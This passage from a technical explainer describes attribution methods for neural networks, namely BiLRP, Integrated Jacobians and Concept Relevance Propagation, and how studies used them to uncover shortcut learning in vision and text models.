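3. Divide each pair's relevance among the pairs of neurons in the layer below, in proportion to the product of their contributions.
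4. Repeat down to the pixels or words.

Let $q_{jk}$ be neuron $j$'s share of the input to neuron $k$ when the network processes $x$:

$$q_{jk} = \frac{a_j\,\rho(w_{jk})}{\sum_{l} a_l\,\rho(w_{lk})}, \qquad \rho(w) = w + \gamma \max(w, 0)$$

With $\gamma = 0$ these are the shares of the basic LRP rule. A larger $\gamma$ gives more of the relevance to positive weights, which makes the shares more stable. Let $q'_{j'k'}$ be the corresponding share for $x'$. The third step is then

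$$R_{jj'} = \sum_{k,k'} q_{jk}\; q'_{j'k'}\; R_{kk'}$$

A pair of neurons receives relevance only if both are active, both feed neurons in the layer above, and those neurons have relevance as a pair. As in LRP, total relevance is conserved if the network has no biases.

Used in this form, the rule is too expensive for large networks. A layer with 100,000 neurons has 10 billion pairs. Eberle and colleagues showed that one can avoid handling the pairs at all, because the starting relevance is a sum with one term for each embedding entry $m$:

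$$R_{kk'} = \sum_m R_{km}\, R'_{k'm}$$

Here $R_{km}$ is $f_m(x)$ if $k = m$ and zero otherwise, and $R'_{k'm}$ is the same for $x'$. Substituting this into the rule gives

$$R_{jj'} = \sum_m \Big(\sum_k q_{jk}\, R_{km}\Big)\Big(\sum_{k'} q'_{j'k'}\, R'_{k'm}\Big)$$

Each bracket now involves only one of the two inputs. It is an ordinary LRP step that starts from a single entry of the embedding instead of from a logit. The result is again a sum over $m$, so the same substitution works in the next layer down, and at the input it gives

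$$\text{BiLRP}(x, x') = \sum_{m=1}^{h} \text{LRP}(f_m, x) \otimes \text{LRP}(f_m, x')$$

where $h$ is the number of entries in the embedding. The symbol $\otimes$ stands for the outer product, a table that multiplies every score in the first heat map by every score in the second. For the ears and grass, the first entry's heat maps are (2, 0) and (1, 0), and the second entry's are (2, 1) and (1, 3). Adding the two outer products gives the table above. Two pixels therefore have a strong positive link if they score highly, with the same sign, in the heat maps for the same embedding entries.

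### Size and cost

If each input has $d$ features, BiLRP produces a $d \times d$ table of scores. A 128 by 128 image has 16,384 pixels, so two such images have about 268 million pixel pairs. Eberle and colleagues added up the scores within squares of 8 by 8 pixels, which leaves 256 squares per image and 65,536 pairs of squares. This doesn't change the total score. They then drew the pairs as lines between the two images, with red for positive scores, blue for negative scores and stronger colours for larger ones. Such drawings usually leave out the lines for the weakest scores.

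The method takes $h$ backward passes per input, so $2h$ for a pair. For ResNet-50, whose embedding has 2,048 entries, that is 4,096 passes. Eberle and colleagues used the last convolutional features of VGG-16, which have 8,192 entries for images of this size. To save time, they added a random projection that shortened the embedding to 100 entries, so 200 passes were enough. The explanation therefore applies to a slightly different similarity score from the one computed on the full embeddings.

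One can also store and reuse an input's heat maps. Comparing a test image with 1,000 training images then takes $1{,}001 \times h$ passes instead of $2{,}000 \times h$. This matters for methods that combine many comparisons, such as XDA, a weighted summary of BiLRP tables.

### A test with known answers

It is hard to check an explanation of a real similarity score because nobody knows the correct explanation. Eberle and colleagues therefore wrote a program that counts the matches between two random sequences of six digits, so the correct explanation of a count is the matching pairs of digits. They then trained a small neural network to reproduce the program's outputs. The network represented each digit as a vector of ten numbers, and the vectors were correlated so that the task was not too easy. It had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and an embedding of 50 entries. Its mean squared error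 dropped to 0.001, which is small for a count of whole matches.

The researchers compared BiLRP with three simpler methods: Saliency, Curvature and Hessian × Product. Saliency squares the product of the two feature values and doesn't use the model. Curvature squares the second derivative. Each method produced a six-by-six table of digit pairs, and the researchers measured how closely it matched the correct table using cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match.

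Saliency and curvature agreed poorly with the correct answers, and saliency didn't separate matching digits from non-matching ones. Hessian × Product did much better but added some incorrect negative links. BiLRP with $\gamma = 0.09$, the best value, removed most of these and had the highest agreement. Since Hessian × Product is BiLRP with $\gamma = 0$, the improvement came entirely from $\gamma$.

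This is good evidence that BiLRP can recover pairwise matches, but the network was tiny compared with an image model, and with photographs there is no correct table to help choose $\gamma$. For VGG-16, Eberle and colleagues used values from 0.5 in layers near the pixels to 0 in layers near the embedding. The test also assumes that the network counts matches in the same way as the program because their outputs are nearly the same, but a network could in principle reach the right count in another way.

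### What VGG-16 matched

Many of the links BiLRP found between photographs from the Pascal VOC 2007 collection were plausible. It linked the eyes of two birds and the front parts of two aeroplanes. In another pair, it linked a horse's muzzle to a sheep's head. In a pair where each picture showed a large animal, most of the similarity came from a small white calf at the side of one picture. Eberle and colleagues selected these pairs, so the examples don't show how common such mismatches are.

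The links also led the researchers to suspect that VGG-16's last convolutional layer (layer 31) had lost information needed to tell people apart. When they compared two photographs of faces using that layer's features, the similarity came mostly from the eyes or the nose, while at layer 17 it came from a larger part of the face. To test their suspicion, they trained support vector machines on the activations of different layers. On a dataset with 605 people, accuracy was 62% at layer 17 and 19% at layer 31. On another with 61 people, it was 92% at layer 17 and 75% at layer 31.

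Eberle and colleagues also tested invariance, meaning that a model's output changes little when the subject of an image moves or turns. Using sports videos, they divided the average similarity of nearby frames by the average similarity of all pairs of frames. This ratio rose from 2.3 at layer 5 to 4.0 at layer 31, which suggests that the top layer recognises athletes in different poses. For a diver, BiLRP attributed the similarity to parts of her rotating body. But for a football player taking a corner, much of it came from the corner flag, which didn't move, and for a golfer, BiLRP linked the similarity to a small red object in the grass. The ratio therefore overstated how well the model handled movement, because the model partly relied on shortcuts to get the right result (a Clever Hans effect).

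BiLRP also helped Eberle and colleagues choose between two models for comparing astronomical tables in textbooks from the 15th to the 17th century. Experts would have needed a lot of time to label enough table pairs for an ordinary accuracy test. The two models were VGG-16 and a network the researchers had designed to detect digits and count adjacent pairs of them. On two tables with the same content, the designed network linked matching pairs of digits even when they were in different places. VGG-16 didn't distinguish between different pairs of digits and linked parts of the table borders.

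### Integrated Jacobians

*An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) derives another table of feature pairs, starting from Integrated Gradients instead of LRP. Integrated Gradients compares a single input with a reference input that carries no information. It multiplies each feature's difference from the reference by the average gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input.

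With two inputs, there are two references, $r$ for $x$ and $r'$ for $x'$. Writing $s(x, x')$ for the similarity score $f(x) \cdot f(x')$, the result is

$$s(x,x') - s(x,r') - s(r,x') + s(r,r') = \sum_{i,i'} (x-r)_i \,(J^\top J')_{ii'}\, (x'-r')_{i'}$$

$$J_{mi} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_m}{\partial x_i}\big(r + \alpha (x - r)\big)\, d\alpha$$

The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of each embedding entry with respect to each feature. $J$ is its average along the line from $r$ to $x$, and $J'$ is the same average for the second input. In practice, one computes each average from $N$ points along the line.

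If both references have an embedding of zero, the last three terms on the left are zero and the table adds up to the similarity score. An input with an embedding of exactly zero is hard to find, so Möller and colleagues used a sequence of padding tokens, which carry no content, as the reference and subtracted its embedding from the embedding of every input. They also replaced cosine similarity with the dot product, because a vector of zeros has no direction.

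These changes alter the model, so it needed fine-tuning. The best modified model had a rank correlation of 0.859 with human similarity ratings, compared with 0.876 for the standard version. The loss is small, but the explanations apply only to the modified model. For an unmodified model, the formula explains the whole left-hand side, which can differ from the similarity score. According to *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a later approximate version works on unmodified models, and its results correlate well enough with the exact ones.

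Integrated Jacobians and BiLRP have the same structure. Writing out the matrix product gives

$$\sum_m \big[(x-r)_i\, J_{mi}\big]\,\big[(x'-r')_{i'}\, J'_{mi'}\big]$$

and each bracket is the Integrated Gradients score of one feature for embedding entry $m$. The method is therefore BiLRP's formula with Integrated Gradients in place of LRP. Eberle and colleagues had noted that other attribution methods could take LRP's place, although the result would no longer be a layer-by-layer Taylor decomposition.

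BiLRP needs a suitable rule for every type of layer, while integrated Jacobians work with any differentiable model but take more computation. The difference between the table's total and the similarity score shows whether $N$ is large enough. For Möller and colleagues' best model, 50 points gave an average error of 0.005 when they explained the score in terms of layer nine's token representations. Layer seven needed 1,000 points for an error of 0.002, and in shallower layers the error had not started to converge even with 2,500. They therefore mostly explained scores in terms of deeper layers, where each token's representation already contains information about the surrounding words.

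Neither formula requires the two inputs to pass through the same network. CLIP, for example, has one encoder for images and another for text, and is trained to make the embeddings of an image and its caption similar. For such a model, $J$ would come from the image encoder and $J'$ from the text encoder, and each entry in the table would link part of the image to a word in the caption. The two embeddings only need to have the same dimension, so that their dot product is defined.

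### What text encoders match

The table for two sentences has one row for each token of the first and one column for each token of the second. In one example from Möller and colleagues, the model gave two sentences about coffee a similarity score of 0.82. The table linked "not … good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other, and "coffee" to "coffee". In another example, "poorly" reversed the meaning of one sentence, and that word's links were negative. At layer eleven, 38% of links were negative.

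A drawing that shows only the strongest links may leave out much of what determined the similarity score. Across 1,000 sentence pairs, Möller and colleagues found that the top 5% of links added up to 77% of the score on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points. For some pairs, the remaining links cancelled most of the top ones or added much more. To bring the standard deviation below 5 points, they had to include at least 78% of all links. They measured this only for sentences, but the same could happen with images.

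Vasileiou and Eberle (2024) adapted BiLRP to transformers in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*. A transformer's attention layers multiply token representations by attention weights that also depend on the tokens, which breaks conservation. Vasileiou and Eberle therefore treated the attention weights as constants during the backward passes, and did the same with the divisor that layer normalization uses to rescale activations. Neither change affects the model's predictions.

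To test BiLRP against known answers, they also fine-tuned BERT, a text encoder, to count the nouns that two sentences share. BiLRP's tables had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the correct ones, compared with 0.62 for Hessian × Product and 0.67 for a baseline that compared the token embeddings. The model's counts had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the true counts on new sentences, so some of BiLRP's apparent errors may accurately reflect the model's mistakes.

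In a second test, they started with an empty sentence and added the original tokens back, beginning with the most relevant. The embedding approached that of the full sentence fastest with BiLRP's ranking. But they ranked each token by the sum of its links, so this test supports BiLRP's token scores and provides little evidence about the individual pairs.

Vasileiou and Eberle then explained all 1,379 sentence pairs in the test set of a standard similarity benchmark and grouped the links by part of speech. For a BERT model that averages its token representations and had no training on similarity, the strongest link was between separators, tokens that BERT adds to every sentence and that carry no meaning. This model's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.47, compared with 0.85 for SBERT, which had been fine-tuned on sentence similarity. SBERT relied much less on links between separators,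 and its strongest links were between nouns, between nouns and separators, and between nouns and verbs.

On biomedical sentences, BERT and SBERT mostly matched identical or nearly identical words, such as "leukemia" with "leukemia" or "cancer" with "cancers". This works when the sentences have the same meaning but fails when one denies what the other states. Both models were less accurate on pairs with low similarity.

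When Vasileiou and Eberle replaced one sentence of each English pair with a translation, a multilingual BERT's rank correlation fell from about 0.5 to between 0.25 and 0.36. In the English-German pairs they examined, links between nouns and between verbs were weaker. Each explanation took about two minutes on an older graphics processor because a pair needs 1,536 backward passes, two for each of the 768 entries in BERT's embedding.

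### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Many classifiers now use embeddings from a large model that learned without labels for the task. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) used BiLRP to look for shortcuts in four such models, all based on ResNet-50. CLIP learned to match images with their captions, and PubMedCLIP is CLIP fine-tuned on medical images. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned to give similar embeddings to two differently cropped and recoloured copies of the same image. For each task, Kauffmann and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the embeddings, then measured its accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer helped.

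The medical task was to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The researchers combined 2,597 scans from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all taken before the pandemic, with 535 scans from a collection on GitHub. All 342 COVID-positive scans came from GitHub, so anything that revealed a scan's source also helped predict its label. BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP rated pairs of positive scans as similar because both had printed annotations, not because of the lungs.

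The classifier's class-balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on positive and negative scans) was 88.6% on the test set. It classified every NIH scan correctly, but its accuracy on the GitHub scans was 75.2%, and it labelled 40% of the GitHub scans from patients without COVID-19 as positive. LRP heat maps showed that the classifier also relied on annotations, including marks in the upper right corner that counted as evidence against COVID-19. The negative GitHub scans had different marks from the negative NIH scans, which explains why the classifier mistook so many of the GitHub ones for positives.

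The GitHub part of the test set contained only 25 negative scans, so the 40% represents 10 images. Comparing the two sources also doesn't isolate the effect of the annotations, because the sources may differ in other ways, such as contrast. Kauffmann and colleagues didn't report a repair for PubMedCLIP.

The truck experiment isolates the shortcut better. It used eight classes of truck from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 400 test images. BiLRP showed that CLIP rated two garbage trucks as similar partly because of a text logo in the lower left corner of both images. SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched the trucks themselves. Kauffmann and colleagues then inserted a similar logo into every test image, so that it no longer indicated a garbage truck. CLIP's accuracy fell by 4.5 percentage points, or 18 images, and 55.1% of its errors were now other trucks labelled as garbage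 trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other models.

In the third task, classifying 16 kinds of fish, many of the photographs showed someone holding the fish. For a pair of such photographs, CLIP matched the people's faces, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched their bodies. To test the effect, the researchers kept only images with people and reweighted them so that a person's presence no longer helped to predict the kind of fish. The table gives each classifier's accuracy in percent, along with that of an ordinary ResNet-50 trained with labels:

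| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on every image | Fish, original | Fish, only images with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The fish results are less clear than the truck results. Only Barlow Twins lost much more accuracy than the supervised model. CLIP lost 2.7 points and the supervised model lost 2.0, even though BiLRP had shown CLIP matching faces and the supervised model matching fish. The errors of SimCLR and Barlow Twins do fit the explanation. In more than 70% of them, the model predicted one of the six kinds of fish that people most often hold in the original photographs, compared with 55.4% for the supervised model. Kauffmann and colleagues reported no repair for this task either.

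They attribute these shortcuts more to how the models learned than to flaws in the data. A person in the centre of a photograph is likely to appear in two different crops, so SimCLR and Barlow Twins can match the crops without representing the fish. Text and faces help CLIP find the right caption. This explanation is plausible, but CLIP also learned from different data, which consisted of images and captions from the internet, so comparing it with the other models cannot fully separate the two causes.

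### How a classifier inherits a shortcut

The COVID-19 classifier was a support vector machine, so its output is a weighted sum of similarity scores between the test scan and the training scans, plus a constant. If printed text makes a test scan more similar to many positive training scans, it raises the terms in the sum for all of those scans.

Suppose that an embedding has two entries, one for printed text and one for lung damage. Every positive training scan has the embedding (10, 1), and every negative one has (−10, −1). The similarity score of two positive scans is 10·10 + 1·1 = 101, and BiLRP would attribute 100 of this to the text. The smallest weight vector that separates the classes with a margin of 1 is (10, 1)/101. The text entry therefore contributes 100/101 of a positive scan's output of 1. A new patient with lung damage but no printed text would have the embedding (−10, 1) and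 an output of −99/101, so the classifier would miss the disease.

The classifier could have separated the training scans by lung damage alone, but this would have required a weight of 1 instead of about 0.1, making the penalty on large weights about 100 times as large. Any classifier trained on the embedding with such a penalty therefore incurs the smallest penalty by relying on whatever dominates the embedding.

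The shortcut affects a classifier's predictions only if it also predicts the labels in that classifier's training data. If text were equally common in positive and negative scans, training would give it little weight. Even then, the embedding can cause problems, because a classifier cannot recover information that the extractor has discarded. If the extractor barely represents fish, every fish classifier built on it has only weak evidence of fish, and even a slight correlation with something else, such as a person, can outweigh that evidence.

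One can correct each classifier separately, but the next one built on the same embedding will have the same weakness. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore repaired CLIP itself by removing the channels in one of its early layers that responded most strongly to text. Removing one channel raised the accuracy on trucks with added logos from 80.5% to 83.8%. Removing five raised it to 85.0%, while accuracy on the original images stayed at about 85%. When they removed twenty, accuracy dropped to 81.2% on both sets of images, so some of these channels were also useful for recognising trucks. The repair could also make CLIP worse at tasks that depend on text, such as recognising road signs.

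### Distances to training images

Kauffmann and colleagues found a related problem in anomaly detection, using LRP instead of BiLRP. Their main example, D2Neighbors, detects manufacturing defects by comparing a new image with training images of flawless products. Its anomaly score is roughly the squared distance to the nearest of them. LRP first divides this score among the training images:

$$R_i = \frac{e^{-\beta d_i}}{\sum_l e^{-\beta d_l}} \times \text{score}$$

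Here $d_i$ is the squared distance to training image $i$, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the nearest images dominate. LRP then divides each share among the pixels according to how much they differ between the two images. To see whether the differences came from coarse shapes or fine detail, the researchers added a step that converts the image into spatial frequencies and back. This leaves the anomaly score unchanged but lets LRP assign relevance to each frequency.

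They tested five kinds of product, including bottles, pills and toothbrushes. Much of the relevance went to the actual defects, but a considerable part went to fine detail all over the image, such as wood grain or toothbrush bristles. To test whether this detail mattered, they switched to a resizing method that improves image quality but smooths away some fine detail. D2Neighbors' average F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. The F1 score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that compares features from a neural network, fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

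To fix this, they blurred all images before training and testing so that neither detector could rely on the finest detail. After this change, D2Neighbors scored 0.93 and PatchCore 0.96 with the new resizing method.

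## Tracing a prediction through latent concepts

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) starts from a single prediction and ranks all the channels of a layer by their contribution to it, including channels nobody suspected. Kauffmann and colleagues, by contrast, already suspected text when they repaired CLIP, so they could look for the channels that responded to it and remove them. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) introduced CRP and appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. For each channel, CRP produces a score, a heat map of the test input, and a set of example images that suggest what the channel responds to.

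### Restricting the backward pass

An LRP backward pass assigns relevance to every neuron between the logit and the pixels, but most users kept only the pixel scores. Each pixel score combines everything the network used that pixel for. Achtibat and colleagues' LRP heat maps for a bird classifier almost always highlighted the head or upper body, whatever the species. A viewer couldn't tell whether the shape of the beak or the colour of the eye had mattered.

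To explain "wolf", LRP sets the relevance of every other class to zero before the backward pass begins. CRP does the same thing again in a hidden layer:

1. Run LRP as usual from the chosen class down to a hidden layer.
2. Keep the relevance of the chosen channels in that layer and set the rest to zero.
3. Continue down to the input.

With the basic LRP rule, the relevance of neuron $j$ in the layer below becomes

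$$R_j(x \mid \theta) = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}} \; m_k \, R_k(x \mid \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of conditions, meaning the class and the chosen channels. The mask $m_k$ is 1 if neuron $k$ belongs to a chosen channel and 0 otherwise. In layers without conditions, every $m_k$ is 1 and the formula is ordinary LRP. For a convolutional channel, the mask keeps its neurons at every position.

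Since the mask only multiplies relevances by 0 or 1, software can apply it during a single backward pass, and it works with the other LRP rules. The heat map shows the relevance that passes through either channel if the two chosen channels are in the same layer, and through both if they are in different layers. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) uses the same masking for models that outline or locate objects.

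The small example used earlier to explain LRP had two neurons, A and B, which fed two others, P and Q. P had a relevance of 8 and Q had −2. Masking Q and then P gives these results:

| | Through P | Through Q | Ordinary LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Sum | 8 | −2 | 6 |

A makes the two largest contributions in the table, but ordinary LRP gives it the lower score because they partly cancel. The conditional scores for P and Q add up to the LRP scores. Likewise, the conditional heat maps for all the channels of a layer add up to the ordinary heat map.

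### Ranking the channels behind a prediction

To score channel $c$ for class $y$, one adds up its conditional heat map over all input positions $i$:

$$R_c(x) = \sum_i R_i(x \mid \{y, c\})$$

Because LRP conserves relevance, this total equals the relevance that the channel's own neurons received, apart from what biases and the epsilon rule absorb. So one unrestricted pass can rank every channel in the network, and a channel needs its own pass only if we want to map it onto the image. On an older graphics processor, Achtibat and colleagues ranked the channels of a VGG-16 network and mapped the top ones in under a second. Mapping all 512 channels of one layer took 11.6 seconds.

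The channels' relevance totals can correct a false impression from a heat map. In one picture of a dog, the ordinary heat map was brightest at the eye, but a channel for fur had a higher total than a channel for eyes. The fur's relevance was spread thinly over many pixels, while the eye's was concentrated on a few.

One can also restrict the sum to part of the image. When a ResNet-34 classified a stork, the top channels for the beak seemed to respond to red and orange, and those for the wing to fine parallel lines and woolly textures. One can then trace a channel's relevance to channels in lower layers. In a picture of a bee-eater, a channel that Achtibat and colleagues called "animal on branch" drew on lower channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers.

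To test the ranking, they switched off the channels of VGG-16's last convolutional layer one at a time and recorded the network's output for images it had classified confidently. When they started with the most relevant channels, the output fell by 85% after 14 channels and by 95% after 20. When they started with the least relevant, it fell by 85% only after 508 of the 512 channels were off. The ranking therefore reflects which channels the network's predictions depend on.

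The size of a channel's score is a poorer guide to the effect of removing it. On average, it took the 58 most relevant channels to account for 85% of the supporting relevance, although removing just 14 had reduced the output by 85%. The choice of layer also matters. In ResNet-34, connections that skip layers let relevance bypass some layers almost entirely. One layer received about 0.6% of the relevance, and switching off all its channels left the average confidence above 80%.

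### How a channel gets its meaning

A high score for channel 350 is of little use until someone knows what channel 350 responds to. A common way to find out is activation maximization, which in its simplest form with real images searches a dataset for those that excite the channel most. Achtibat and colleagues proposed relevance maximization, which searches for the images in which the channel had the most relevance for a prediction. The two methods rank images by

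$$T_{\text{act}}(x) = \sum_p a_{pc}(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad T_{\text{rel}}(x) = \sum_p R_{pc}(x \mid \theta)$$

where $p$ runs over the channel's positions. Both also have a version that takes the maximum over positions instead of the sum.

A strongly active channel can have zero relevance. Suppose the channel connects only to one ReLU neuron, with weight 1, and a second channel feeds the same neuron with weight −2. In one image both channels have activation 10, so the neuron's input is 10 − 20 = −10. The ReLU outputs 0, and no relevance flows back. In another image the activations are 3 and 0, so the neuron is active and passes all its relevance to the first channel. Activation maximization would choose the first image, while relevance maximization would choose the second.

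For example, the images that most strongly activated channel 350 in one of VGG-16's upper layers showed brightly coloured cars and vegetables with a coarse texture, and eight of the ten classes with the highest average activation were vehicles. When ranked by relevance instead, the top images were mostly grey, and the top three classes were alligator, limousine and crocodile. For the most relevant alligator picture, the channel ranked second in its layer, with 5.1% of the total absolute relevance. For the ambulance picture that activated it most, it ranked 27th, with 0.8%. Someone who had seen only the images with the highest activation would probably have called it a car channel and misread its role in classifying alligators.

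Across VGG-16's convolutional layers, switching between the sum and the maximum also generally changed the selection less for relevance maximization than for activation maximization. In another channel, the sum of relevance, the maximum of relevance and the sum of activation all selected underwater and seaside scenes, while the maximum of activation selected the legs of long-haired dogs. Relevance-based selection is therefore more stable, but not necessarily more accurate, because the relevance scores depend on the LRP rules.

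Because relevance depends on the class, one can also select images for one class at a time. For one VGG-16 channel, the three classes with the highest average relevance were strawberry, ambulance and hen. The images showed red berries, red stripes and red combs, so the channel probably responds to red. To make such themes easier to see, Achtibat and colleagues cropped each image and blacked out the parts that had little relevance for the channel. Searching 50,000 images to find reference images for all 13 convolutional layers took 27 minutes, and preparing the crops took another 50 minutes, but this is necessary only once per model.

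These reference images illustrate a concept, but the procedure doesn't show that they caused the network to learn it. In their main example, a "fur" channel in VGG-16, Achtibat and colleagues used images held out of training, so the images cannot have affected what the network learned. Even when the images come from the training set, a high score only measures how the trained network responds to them. The network might have learned to detect fur from thousands of other photographs.

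### Shortcuts found through channels

Achtibat and colleagues used CRP to examine a photograph of a safe in which a heat map had highlighted a watermark. They ranked the channels of a VGG-16 network by their relevance within the watermark. The images that most strongly activated one of the top channels, number 361, showed thin white lines such as spider webs and whiskers. The images in which the channel was most relevant to the prediction mostly showed written characters.

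They then switched off the 20 channels with the most relevance in the watermark, one after another. The network could still recognise the safe without these channels, although the watermark had helped it. They also searched for other classes in which channel 361 was relevant and found similar watermarks on photographs of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. These watermarks were so faint that people checking the dataset could easily have missed them. The evidence for these other classes comes from conditional heat maps, and the researchers reported switching off channels only for the safe.

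Channel 361 also had legitimate uses, such as recognising a puma's whiskers. Removing it altogether could make the network worse at other classes, so the researchers suggested correcting only the affected classes.

In another photograph, of a man standing in water, the network relied more heavily on a shortcut. VGG-16 classified the picture as "swimming trunks", but the top five channels responded to the water and to the man's upper body, skin and hair. Switching off the channels for bare skin quickly lowered the network's confidence.

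A third shortcut appeared in a VGG-16 network trained to classify skin lesions. Many photographs in its dataset contain colourful plasters, which have no medical meaning. For one such photograph, the most relevant channel in an upper layer was channel 248, which responded to plasters. Achtibat and colleagues copied the activations from the area of a plaster into the network's activations for 160 images without one. On average, the score for a harmless mole rose the most, and the score for class 0, evidently melanoma, fell the most. When they replaced the activations of plasters in 25 images with those of plain skin, the score for a harmless mole fell.

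This is good evidence that plasters affect the diagnosis. It is weaker evidence about channel 248, because the researchers copied the activations of every channel in the area. Changing channel 248 alone would have tested the explanation more directly.

### The user study

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether CRP helps people notice a shortcut. They trained two VGG-16 networks. In the first network's training data, only the photographs of 30 classes had thick black borders, so a border helped to predict the label. In the second network's training data, every photograph had one. The researchers chose test images for which removing the border lowered the first network's logit by at least 20% and changed the second's by less than 2%.

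They recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, and assigned 25 to each of five explanation methods. Each person saw 14 explanations, half from each network, and judged for each one whether the border had affected the prediction. Besides CRP, LRP and Integrated Gradients, the study included Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heat map from a late convolutional layer, and SHAP, which estimates the effect of image regions by removing them in different combinations.

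| Explanation | Correct answers (%) | Confidence (%) | Perceived clarity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP | 80.9 | 76.1 | 64.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7 | 70.5 | 64.9 |
| SHAP | 58.3 | 74.2 | 67.7 |
| LRP | 56.6 | 74.3 | 71.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7 | 77.0 | 70.7 |

Integrated Gradients hardly helped, since guessing would give 50%, but the people who used it were the most confident. CRP did best by a wide margin but received the lowest score for clarity. Its users noticed 89.1% of the cases where the border mattered and correctly ruled it out in 72.6% of the cases where it didn't.

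The comparison wasn't entirely even. The CRP group saw heat maps for four channels, with example images and a written label for each, while the other groups saw one heat map. Software suggested the labels, and the researchers edited some of them. A label that mentioned a border would have revealed much of the answer. The study therefore supports the combination but doesn't show how much the conditional heat maps contributed. The participants also knew which shortcut to look for, which someone checking a new model often would not.

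### Channels that encode several concepts

CRP explanations usually treat each channel as one concept. Achtibat and colleagues adopted this assumption for simplicity and acknowledged that it doesn't always hold. They cited earlier work that found few channels with several meanings in networks trained on ImageNet, but their own channel 350 responded to both cars and coarse textures.

This is a serious problem for CRP because the mask can only keep or remove a whole channel. If a channel responds to both pointed ears and leaves, its conditional heat map for a wolf in a forest marks both, and its score combines them. The reference images may show only leaves, which would make the ears easy to overlook. In a picture of a koala, four of the five most relevant channels highlighted the animal's face, and Achtibat and colleagues couldn't say what they represented.

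Several channels can also share a concept. Four VGG-16 channels responded to buttons and keys, and their activation maps looked alike. But when the network classified a remote control, two channels for round buttons mostly had positive relevance, and one for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed. Merging the four into a single "button" concept would hide how the network distinguished the two objects.

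*PURE* (2024) proposes splitting a neuron with several meanings into "virtual" neurons with one meaning each. If a neuron responds to both hairy dogs and mazes, different neurons in the layers below probably activate it in the two cases. The procedure is as follows:

1. Collect the images that excite the neuron most.
2. For each image, run a partial backward pass from the neuron to find out how much each lower neuron contributed.
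3. Group images with similar lists of contributions, using the k-means clustering algorithm.
4. Treat each group as a separate virtual neuron.

PURE assumes that each concept has its own circuit. If two concepts relied on mostly the same lower neurons, PURE would have difficulty separating them. The user also has to choose the number of groups, since k-means doesn't determine it.

Another approach replaces channels with directions in activation space. Suppose that one can write a layer's activations as $a = \sum_c s_c v_c + e$, where $v_c$ is the direction for concept $c$, $s_c$ is its strength in this input, and $e$ is the part that no direction covers. Neuron $k$ in the next layer, with weight vector $w_k$, then receives

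$$w_k \cdot a = \sum_c s_c \,(w_k \cdot v_c) + w_k \cdot e$$

Each direction contributes one term, and LRP can divide relevance among these terms as it does among neurons. CRP can then mask a direction as it masks a channel. The term for $e$ also receives relevance, and this part of the prediction is not assigned to any concept.

Two common ways to find such directions are probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to tell inputs with a concept from inputs without it, and its weights provide the direction. Probes require labelled examples, so they find only concepts that someone thought to look for. They can also detect a concept that the network represents but doesn't use. Sparse autoencoders need no labels. They learn a large set of directions, only a few of which are active for each input. The strength and relevance assigned to a direction can depend on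 which other directions are in the set.

Many researchers still use single channels as concepts. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) treats each channel as one concept when it applies CRP to a convolutional network that makes predictions for different cell types from genetic sequences. The conditional maps show which bases in the sequence contributed to a given channel.

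### Extending the method to transformers

CRP needs a sound LRP backward pass, which is harder to define for transformers because their attention layers break conservation. Vasileiou and Eberle had to solve the same problem for BiLRP. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and didn't redistribute relevance through the multilayer perceptrons. This is a particular drawback for concept-based explanations, because the neurons in the multilayer perceptrons are obvious candidates for concepts.

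In 2024, a team that included Achtibat and Dreyer introduced AttnLRP, a version of LRP with rules for attention. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a simplified form based on it:

$$R(x) = x \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_x z$$

Here $z$ is the output to be explained, $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication, and $\widetilde{\nabla}_x$ is a gradient with modified derivatives at nonlinear, attention and normalization layers. The calculation takes one backward pass and gives the same result as the epsilon rule, apart from a rescaling in each layer.

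This kind of backward pass also reaches the hidden neurons, so in principle one can mask them as in CRP. Such masking was not routine by January 2025, when Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* that CRP was not yet available for vision transformers. They used enlarged low-resolution maps for those models instead.

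### Making an inventory of a whole model

A model has thousands of neurons, too many for anyone to inspect each one's reference images by hand. SemanticLens automates this with a second model, such as CLIP, that embeds images and text in the same space. For each neuron, it takes the images that excite the neuron most, uses CRP to crop them to the relevant part, and averages the embeddings of the crops. In Dreyer and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, 30 images per neuron were enough for a stable average. A search for "watermark", for example, then returns the neurons whose averages are closest to the word's embedding. CRP scores show which of these neurons mattered for a given prediction.

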